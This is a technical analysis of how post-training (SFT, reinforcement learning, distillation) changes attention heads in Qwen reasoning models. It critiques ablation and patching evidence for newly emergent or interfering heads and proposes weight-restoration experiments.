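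Reinforcement learning and SFT both changed the query and key weights most. These weights determine where heads attend, so a large change could redirect a head as well as strengthen it. SFT made larger changes overall and altered the middle-layer MLPs more. Rajani and colleagues take their results as a preliminary sign that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills and SFT replaces old skills with new ones. They tried freezing parts of the model during training to find the cause of SFT's damage, but the results were inconclusive because scores improved on GPQA Diamond and fell on other tests.

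Park and colleagues also cite Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork of a model's weights. This fits the idea of small, targeted edits, but the changed weights could still be spread across many heads. Each query head in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has roughly 400,000 weights of its own. If training changed one in ten weights, spread evenly across the model, about 40,000 would change in every head.

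There is evidence of reuse even in SFT. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compares models before and after SFT using crosscoders, which describe both models' activations with one common set of features. It reports that SFT repurposed features the models shared and suppressed features found only in the base model. Gradient blocking, which limits what training can change, eliminated reasoning when applied to the shared features but not when applied to the base-only ones.

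The shared features may be needed for much more than reasoning, so losing reasoning when they are blocked is weaker evidence than it seems. Steering the base model with features identified as important for reasoning raised its performance by only 3.46%. The study also concerns features, which are patterns in a model's activations that many heads can help produce, so the base model could already have had a feature even if post-training changed the heads that produce it.

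### Comparing models on the same text

Differences in text complicate Park and colleagues' comparison. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few sentences. They gave the distilled 14B model and its base, Qwen-14B, the same solutions, written by the distilled model, and examined the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model.

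These heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model and gave less to less prominent sentences, so attention was more concentrated. The base model also had receiver heads, so post-training seems to have strengthened existing heads more than it created new ones. However, the top 16 heads may differ between the models, in which case the 1.8 figure would not describe how any particular head changed.

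Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous" because they found no such difference between the distilled Llama-8B model and its base. The distilled Llama model still solves problems with long written reasoning, so distillation apparently does not always sharpen receiver heads.

Which heads seem to change also depends on the measure of importance. The ghost heads in OLMo-3-7B stand out only under greedy patching, which is based on the model's top choice. For example, if only two tokens are possible and patching a head raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51%, the top choice changes from wrong to right even though the probabilities have barely moved.

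*Ghost Heads Across Training* tracks ghost heads through pretraining, a second stage called mid-training, and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning without SFT first. They were most prominent when the training objective changed and faded as each stage went on. During mid-training, the effects of patching became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed.

A researcher who used only greedy patching could therefore mistake a temporary disturbance for a new reasoning head. This error is less likely in Park and colleagues' circuits because KL divergence accounts for the whole distribution. Ghost heads are also a poor explanation for the heads that emerged during SFT, because most of those heads stayed in the circuit.

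RL-Zero did not restore the ghost heads. It raised pass@1 without changing pass@32, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve in 32 attempts. Tests of the model's sensitivity to noise and of reranking its answers with a verifier suggested a diffuse shift across the whole model. That supports reuse but conflicts with Park and colleagues' description of reinforcement learning as a targeted edit of a few heads. The models and methods differ, so both descriptions could be right for the runs they cover.

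### Removing and swapping heads in both models

To test whether post-training made a head more important, researchers can remove it from both the base and post-trained models and compare the percentage of its score that each model loses. Percentages are fairer than raw losses because the models start from different scores. Park and colleagues' published scores allow a rough version of this comparison. Across their four tests, the distilled 1.5B model lost 13 of its 109 correct answers (12%) when emergent heads were removed, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 8 of its 57 (14%). These figures give no sign that the heads became more important, though they are noisy and the two ablations may have removed different numbers of heads.

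Even a clear difference would not reveal whether a head had a new role, because removing a head that does its old job more strongly could cause the same extra damage as removing one that does a new job. Researchers would also need to compare what the head writes in the two models. On the same text, with the same input to the head, its outputs might be related by

$$a_{post} \approx c \cdot a_{pre}$$

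If the head's output is (2, 1) in the base model and (4, 2) in the post-trained one, then $c$ is 2 and training has only strengthened the head. If its output after training is (−1, 2) instead, no value of $c$ can scale the old output to match the new one.

Swapping heads between models then shows whether these changes affect the answers. The predictions below assume that the head contributes to the gain from post-training.

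| Experiment | If training strengthened the head | If training gave it a new role |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the base model | reasoning suffers somewhat | reasoning may not suffer |
| Put the base version into the post-trained model | part of the gain disappears | part of the gain disappears |
| Scale up that base version | the lost gain returns | the lost gain does not return |

Swapping a head's activations between models can transfer an improvement that arose in an earlier layer, because activations carry the effects of everything the model computed before them. Swapping the head's weights tests changes in the head itself, but the swapped head may receive input unlike anything it had in training.

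Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of selected heads in Goat and FLoat and inserted them into Llama-7B while it processed the same prompt. Replacing only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to give Llama-7B the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. The base model could evidently use those outputs without further training, so the models' internal representations must have stayed largely compatible. But they chose the heads from the enlarged circuits, so the experiment does not separate the original heads from those added later.

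Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, used the same two 1.5B models that Park and colleagues compared. They replaced one kind of weight matrix at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the distilled model's version, then tested the result on AIME'24 without retraining.

| Weights taken from the distilled model | Correct out of 30 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2,421 |
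| output matrices of attention | 6 | 5,418 |
| query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| all | 7 | 11,892 |

Swapping in the new output matrices changes how the heads write their results, but keeps the base model's weights that control where the heads attend and what they collect. With this swap, the model gets almost as many answers right as the distilled one, which would suggest that the base model's heads already collect much of the information needed. However, the gain of four answers is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the same swap brought no notable gain at 7B.

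Shao and Wu trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. They froze the MLPs and the query, key and value matrices, but trained the output matrices, the normalisation weights and the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. The MATH-500 score rose from 83.6% to 89.0%, compared with 90.6% when they trained everything. When they froze the output matrices too, the score fell to 75.6%.

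Most of the gain on this test therefore did not require retraining the query and key weights, which control where heads attend. Ordinary fine-tuning may still work differently, and Rajani and colleagues found the largest changes in the same weights that Shao and Wu froze. A head that collects the same information but writes it differently falls somewhere between a strengthened head and one with a new role.

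### Reasoning that was already there

A more recent study shows reuse more directly. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models using GRPO with written reasoning switched off. On 90 AIME problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, a gain of about four standard errors even if each problem is treated as a single observation, and its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model already scored 74% with reasoning switched on, so GRPO might have taught it something new or only made its existing reasoning easier to reach.

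To find out, Zhu and colleagues compared two average changes in the residual stream on the same text. Let $v$ be the change when reasoning is switched on in the original model, and $\delta$ the change caused by GRPO with reasoning off. Training's progress towards reasoning mode is then

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

If $v$ is (2, 0) and $\delta$ is (1.12, 1.16), then $\alpha$ is 0.56. These vectors are invented, but their proportions match those in the 8B model. GRPO moved that model a little over halfway towards reasoning mode, and about as far in other directions. In the 4B and 1.7B models, $\alpha$ was 0.40 and 0.21.

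They then swapped activations between the original and trained 8B models while the models generated text. In each layer, they swapped activations only along the eight directions in the original model that best captured the difference between its two modes. Giving the trained model the original's values removed 75% of its gain. The reverse swap gave the original model a considerable part of that gain.

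When reasoning is turned off, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block. Zhu and colleagues found that a small set of heads in the original model keeps reasoning off by attending to this block. The shift caused by GRPO passes through the same heads, so in this case reinforcement learning changed the effect of heads that already controlled the behaviour.

In another test, they multiplied the entire weight change from GRPO by a constant. Accuracy with reasoning off rose to at most 72%, below the original model's 74% with reasoning on. When they tripled the change, 51% of answers contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 answers with reasoning off.

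This is strong evidence that most of the gain came from reasoning the model could already do. But Qwen3 had learned its reasoning mode in earlier post-training, so the experiment shows one round of post-training reusing what an earlier round had produced. It does not show whether the earlier round created new roles for heads. Qwen2.5-Math, the base model in Park and colleagues' study, has no comparable mode to reactivate.

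Researchers can also swap small groups of heads. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* describes activation patching between a base model and a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, using 17 heads selected from 1,008 candidates. For the emergent heads, the best test would be a weight swap between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled version. Each head has its own query matrix and block of the output matrix, so researchers could restore the base model's weights for these parts of the 32 emergent heads without changing the shared keys and values.

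As a control, they would also restore many random groups of 32 heads from the same layers. If restoring the emergent heads removed no more of the distillation gain than restoring random heads, the circuit labels would not have identified where training made its important changes. If it removed much more, scaling up the restored heads would show whether distillation had mainly strengthened them.

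## Can post-training add heads that interfere with reasoning?

Park and colleagues suspect that some of the heads that emerge in post-training confuse the model. If so, training gives these heads a role that lowers accuracy, and removing one from the trained model should raise its score. But a harmful head may have been just as harmful before training, so finding one does not prove the claim. This possibility has not been ruled out for the erroneous-processing heads that Li and colleagues found in post-trained models.

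### What would show interference

Suppose researchers suspect a particular group of heads. Three results together would make a strong case that training made them harmful:

1. Removing the group from the trained model raises its score by more than removing random groups from the same layers does.
2. Removing the group from the base model brings no such gain.
3. Putting the group's old weights back into the trained model also raises its score, again by more than doing so for random groups.

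Restoring the heads' old weights shows whether the harmful change is in the heads themselves. Post-training could also cause interference without changing a head's weights or output, by changing a later layer so that the same output now leads to mistakes. The next table shows what each explanation predicts if removing the group of heads helps the trained model.

| Explanation | Remove the heads from the base model | Restore their old weights in the trained model |
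|---|---|---|
| Training made the heads harmful | no gain | score rises |
| The heads were already harmful | score rises | little change |
| Later layers now respond badly to the heads | no gain | little change |

In *Thinking Sparks!*, removing emergent heads added 3 correct answers out of 341 in the distilled 7B model and 17 in its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which never had the distillation training. If distillation had added heads that interfere with reasoning, we would expect the larger gain in the distilled model. Neither gain reaches two standard errors, so this rough comparison doesn't show that distillation made the heads more or less harmful.

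### Qwen3-8B with thinking off

Park and colleagues' other evidence about surplus heads comes from Qwen3-8B. Many heads appeared in the model's circuit only when its written reasoning, or thinking, was off, and none appeared only when it was on. The team zeroed about 5 to 10 of the thinking-off heads, less than 1% of the model's 1,152, and separately scaled them to half strength.

In the table, the brackets give the change in the number of correct answers compared with the intact model with thinking off.

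| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off | Off, heads removed | Off, heads halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 36.6 (+2) | 20.0 (−3) |
| AIME'25 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 (+2) | 23.3 (+3) |
| AMC | 89.1 | 67.4 | 61.4 (−5) | 56.6 (−9) |
| GPQA | 63.1 | 44.9 | 49.4 (+9) | 51.0 (+12) |
| MATH | 93.8 | 81.4 | 83.6 (+11) | 81.8 (+2) |

Removing the heads raises four scores and lowers one. Park and colleagues emphasise the AIME gains, which are the largest in percentage points, but each is only two problems. Across all 841 questions, the number of correct answers rises from 565 to 584, or about 1.1 standard errors. None of the five separate changes reaches one standard error. This experiment also lacks a random-head control.

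Halving the heads' strength adds only five correct answers in total. If the heads interfered with reasoning, weakening them by half should help about half as much as removing them. Only MATH fits that pattern. On AIME'24, removing the heads helps but halving their strength hurts, and on the AMC, halving hurts more than removal. A network need not respond in proportion to the size of a change, but small random differences are a simpler explanation for these mixed results.

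Even if the gain from removing the heads is real, they account for little of the accuracy the model loses when thinking is off. Turning thinking back on adds 149 correct answers, nearly eight times as many as removing the heads does.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the same model with thinking off, averaged over 64 answers per AIME problem and 10 per GPQA question:

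| Test | Qwen team, intact | Park and colleagues, intact | Park and colleagues, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| AIME'25 | 20.9 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.3 | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 83.6 |

On AIME'25 and MATH, Park and colleagues' intact model scores well below the Qwen team's result, and removing heads only brings it closer to that result. This problem doesn't affect the gains on AIME'24 and GPQA.

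The gap on MATH is about 30 questions, which is too large to be chance. Different sampling settings may explain it. With thinking off, the Qwen team used a temperature of 0.7 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which discourages repetition by making tokens that have already appeared less likely. Park and colleagues report a temperature of 0.6, the Qwen team's setting for thinking on, and mention no penalty. If their intact model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, removing heads could have raised the MATH score by stopping the repetition.

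### More attempts per problem

Park and colleagues also sampled up to 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem with thinking off. They compared the versions on pass@k and success@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the first $k$ sampled.

The intact model kept a slight lead on pass@k as $k$ increased. On success@k, the model with the heads removed led for one or two answers, then the intact model overtook it. The version with halved heads was behind throughout. Park and colleagues conclude that the extra heads add noise when the model has only one or two attempts, but help it find different solutions when it has many.

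A head could interfere with reasoning on some problems and help on others. For example, the intact model might solve each of two test problems 30% of the time. Without the head, it might solve one 80% of the time and never solve the other.

| Measure | Intact | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 40% |
| pass@8 | 94% | 50% |

Removing this head would help a user who takes the model's first answer, but it would leave a user who can check eight answers much worse off.

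However, comparing pass@k with success@k is a poor way to detect this. The answers are sampled independently, so the first is no more likely to be right than the fortieth. The two measures therefore have the same expected value, but success@k is noisier because it ignores every answer after the first $k$. Success@1 uses only one answer to each of the 30 problems, so chance affects it more than pass@1, which averages over all the answers. If the intact model also leads on pass@1, the more reliable measure shows no gain on AIME'24, and the rise from 30.0 to 36.6 was due to chance.

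Removing the thinking-off heads lowered pass@$k$ at large $k$, so those heads were probably doing something useful. If they had only caused errors, removing them should have improved accuracy without lowering pass@$k$ at large $k$. The Qwen team saw that pattern when it applied reinforcement learning to an early version of the 8B model, whose AIME'24 score rose from 55.0 to 67.6 while pass@64 stayed at 90.0.

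### Heads recruited by a prompt

Even a real gain in Qwen3-8B would not show that post-training added the heads, because its thinking and non-thinking modes use the same weights. The modes differ only in the empty reasoning block that turns thinking off.

Park and colleagues saw the same effect in the distilled 7B model, which has no thinking-off mode. When they built its circuit from answers without the marker that opens a reasoning block, the circuit contained many more heads. They compare this larger circuit to the thinking-off circuit in Qwen3-8B and suggest that it may include heads that interfere with reasoning. The distilled model was not trained further between its two circuits, so the extra heads came from the change in text.

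Post-training could still have shaped what these heads do. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 8B model learned both modes by distillation. It first imitated answers that larger Qwen3 models wrote in each mode, then learned to match a larger model's token probabilities on its own answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that this training taught the model to respond directly after the empty block. Park and colleagues compare only the two modes of the finished model. Researchers could test whether distillation also changed the thinking-off heads by running Qwen3-8B-Base, the version before post-training, on the same text and removing the same heads.

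The paper also describes the extra heads in two ways that are hard to reconcile. If they compensate for the missing reasoning, removing them should lower the score, but if they are redundant or overactive, removing them should leave the score unchanged or raise it. A large group of heads could contain some of each kind, but the paper doesn't give a rule for telling them apart before the ablation.

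Two other gains in *Thinking Sparks!* also don't fit the claim. In the distilled 7B model, the largest pooled gain followed the removal of base-model heads, which would suggest interference from old heads rather than new ones. The best-supported gain overall, 7 points on MATH, came from halving GRPO heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before it had any GRPO training, so any interference from those heads was already present.

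Removing heads linked to post-training therefore raised the trained model's total score only for the emergent heads in the distilled 7B model, where the gain was three correct answers.

### Mistakes after SFT and GRPO

The behaviour of the trained models gives better reason to suspect interference. Park and colleagues found that after SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often replaced a few lines of algebra with long substitutions or began with unnecessary theory. This behaviour, known as overthinking, came with more new errors than new successes. After GRPO, the model organised long problems better, but it made more basic arithmetic errors and less often used a short program to check its work. Some checkpoints got stuck in loops of function calls.

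One of their examples is an AIME'24 problem that the base model solved and both trained versions missed. It gives the expression

$$(75+117i)z + \frac{96+144i}{z}$$

and asks how large its real part can get if the complex number $z$ has an absolute value of 4. Writing $z$ as $4(\cos\theta + i\sin\theta)$ turns the real part into $324\cos\theta - 432\sin\theta$. The largest value of such an expression is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients:

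$$\sqrt{324^2 + 432^2} = 540$$

Park and colleagues attribute the base model's correct answer, 540, to the Python code it wrote, but the model gave that answer before writing the code to confirm it.

After 1,000 steps of SFT, the model used the method above and also reached 540. It then began rechecking its calculation, made a mistake, and ended with 286. After 2,500 steps of GRPO, the model made a sign error when it multiplied the complex numbers and got $324\cos\theta + 504\sin\theta$, whose maximum is about 599. It also mishandled the square root.

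The SFT failure looks very much like interference because the model had the right answer and lost it, but these examples don't show which heads were responsible. SFT and GRPO can change weights throughout the model, including in the MLPs, and any of those changes could explain a difference between two answers. Each example is also a single sample from a model that chooses tokens partly at random. The base model solves only about 13% of AIME'24 problems and could easily miss this one on another attempt.

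The GRPO example is especially hard to attribute to emergent heads. The checkpoint probably came from the run on OpenR1-Math-220k, and if so, its circuit had only one emergent head. Scaling up that head in the base model hardly changed the AIME'24 score.

The same two checkpoints also solved a problem about walking speeds on which the base model repeated its equations endlessly. Rechecking ruined the SFT model's answer, but it can catch mistakes in other solutions. A head that promotes rechecking might therefore cause this error and still raise overall accuracy.

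Researchers could test the heads at the point where each solution goes wrong. They would give the GRPO model its own text up to just before the wrong sign, remove one head for the next token, and see whether the correct minus sign becomes more likely. They would test heads inside and outside the emergent group, then repeat the test in the base model on the same text. If removing a head corrected the sign only in the trained model, that would be direct evidence that training introduced the interference, at least for that token.

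Qwen3-32B provides better-measured evidence that post-training can reduce reasoning accuracy somewhat. Its AIME'24 score with thinking on was 83.8 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It fell to 81.9 when the Qwen team added the thinking-off mode and to 81.4 after reinforcement learning on general tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score fell from 68.4 to 65.7 over the same two stages. The Qwen team suggest that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and say they accepted this to make the model more versatile.

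Each of these AIME scores averages 64 answers per problem. If single runs vary by about 6 points, as they do for the distilled 7B model, chance would typically shift the difference between two of these averages by about one point. The 2.4-point drop is therefore probably more than sampling noise, but it comes from one series of training runs, and changes anywhere in the network could have caused it.

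### Fine-tuning as a removable wrapper

Experiments on much smaller models give clear evidence that fine-tuning can add a part that hides an older ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining were for the letter *a* and 0.1% were for *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every training example right by counting *a* and adding one.

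After this training, the model did badly at counting *a*. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons made it better at counting *a* and worse at counting *b*. A linear readout from the middle of the fine-tuned network could still recover the number of *a*s. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had kept the old ability and added a small "wrapper" that changed its output. These results were clearest at small learning rates.

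They found similar signs in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In two versions, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12%, and 30 steps of the new training raised it to 56% and 44%. A model pretrained without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%, so the fine-tuned models seem to have kept some of what they had learned about twists.

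A wrapper of this kind is close to what the interference claim describes, but it differs in two ways. First, Jain and colleagues deleted neurons, not heads, and chose the ones whose removal would most help the old task. Second, deleting them made the model worse at the task it had just learned, whereas an interfering reasoning head would lower accuracy on the kind of problem that post-training was meant to improve.

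In *Thinking Sparks!*, removing the SFT heads from the SFT model dropped its scores almost to zero. If these heads were only a wrapper covering up the abilities of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing them should have brought the scores back to about the base model's level. The heads must therefore have been doing something the model needed, though they may also have covered up some abilities. Zeroing a head removes its old function along with anything training added, so ablation is a poor test for a wrapper built into a useful head.

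Restoring the old weights is a gentler test, because it removes only what training changed. Researchers can also do it gradually. If $W_{base}$ and $W_{post}$ are a head's weights before and after training, they can replace them with

$$W(c) = W_{post} + c\,(W_{base} - W_{post})$$

The head has its post-trained weights at $c = 0$ and its weights from before post-training at $c = 1$. A weight that went from 0.5 to 0.9 in training would be 0.7 at $c = 0.5$. As $c$ increases, the score should rise at some point if training made the head harmful and fall if training made it useful. A fall is harder to interpret than a rise because it could also happen if later layers have adapted to the new version of the head.

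The closest published experiments restore individual weights anywhere in the model, not whole heads. In one, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) ranked the weights in fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B by how much they had changed relative to their original size, then restored them to their pretrained values, starting with the largest changes. Many of the changes contributed nothing to performance, and some seemed to lower it. This supports the general idea that SFT can make harmful changes, but the study is about a model's knowledge, and the restored weights could belong to heads or MLPs.

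Restoring old weights can also remove useful changes. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) compares several ways to limit or repair the damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, raised its RTE score from 59.6% to 90.6%. Its scores fell on five of nine other tests and rose on four. One repair method, WiSE-FT, blends the old and new weights throughout the model. It raised one of the damaged scores from 63.1% to 70.5%, close to the original 72.2%, but it also lowered one of the improved scores from 50.5% to 46.2% and the RTE score from 90.6% to 87.7%.

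Some side effects of SFT may be avoidable without undoing its benefits. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* concludes that SFT can teach reasoning without suppressing base-only features, but the harm in that study is to general performance, not reasoning.

### What else could raise the scores

The best case for interference combines three findings. Fine-tuning can hide an old ability behind a small component that can be removed, single heads can push a solution towards a wrong token, and SFT made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B miss problems it had solved before. It would be surprising if training never made a head harmful in this way. No experiment has yet shown in one model that a head became harmful during training and that undoing the change to that head raises accuracy.

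Chance could account for most of the gains in *Thinking Sparks!*. Even if repeated runs confirm some of them, they may occur because removing a head makes more answers readable to the scoring software or shortens the output. For example, an SFT model that stops at 540 instead of checking again gets the complex-number problem right, even if none of its mathematical steps has improved. To separate these effects from better reasoning, researchers would have to find the first wrong step in a sample of solutions.

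A head can also lower performance on one task because it improves performance on another. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) screened heads for candidates, then tested combinations, and found small groups whose removal improved performance on a chosen task without further training. They also analysed a simplified attention model with two tasks that need conflicting features. They proved that training concentrates these features in particular heads, and that removing those heads improves performance on one task but reduces it on the other. This happens even when training has found the best possible solution for the two tasks together.

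A simpler example shows why. Suppose a head adds the same number, $c$, to the output on two tasks. The right output is 0 on task A and 2 on task B, and the training loss is the total squared error:

$$c^2 + (c-2)^2$$

The loss is lowest at $c = 1$, where each task has a squared error of 1. Removing the head sets $c$ to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4. Someone who tested only task A would conclude that the head interferes, even though removing it increases the overall loss.

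This explanation fits the mixed results from Qwen3-8B, where removing heads raised scores on four tests but lowered the AMC score. It also doesn't require post-training to have a special effect, because pretraining involves far more conflicting tasks. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that removing the heads helps across a broad range of problems, including ones they did not use to choose the heads.

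Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that a small set of heads in Qwen3-8B keeps reasoning off by attending to the empty thinking block in the prompt. These heads lower accuracy, and they almost certainly acquired this role in post-training, when the model learned what the empty block means. They may be the clearest example of post-training adding interference with reasoning, though the interference is deliberate, because a user who turns thinking off wants a short answer.

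Park and colleagues chose their heads from the thinking-off circuit, so they may have removed some heads that suppress thinking. If so, the ablation would have partly turned thinking back on, and the higher scores would come from extra written reasoning rather than from removing heads that interfere with reasoning. Comparing answer lengths before and after ablation would be an easy first check.
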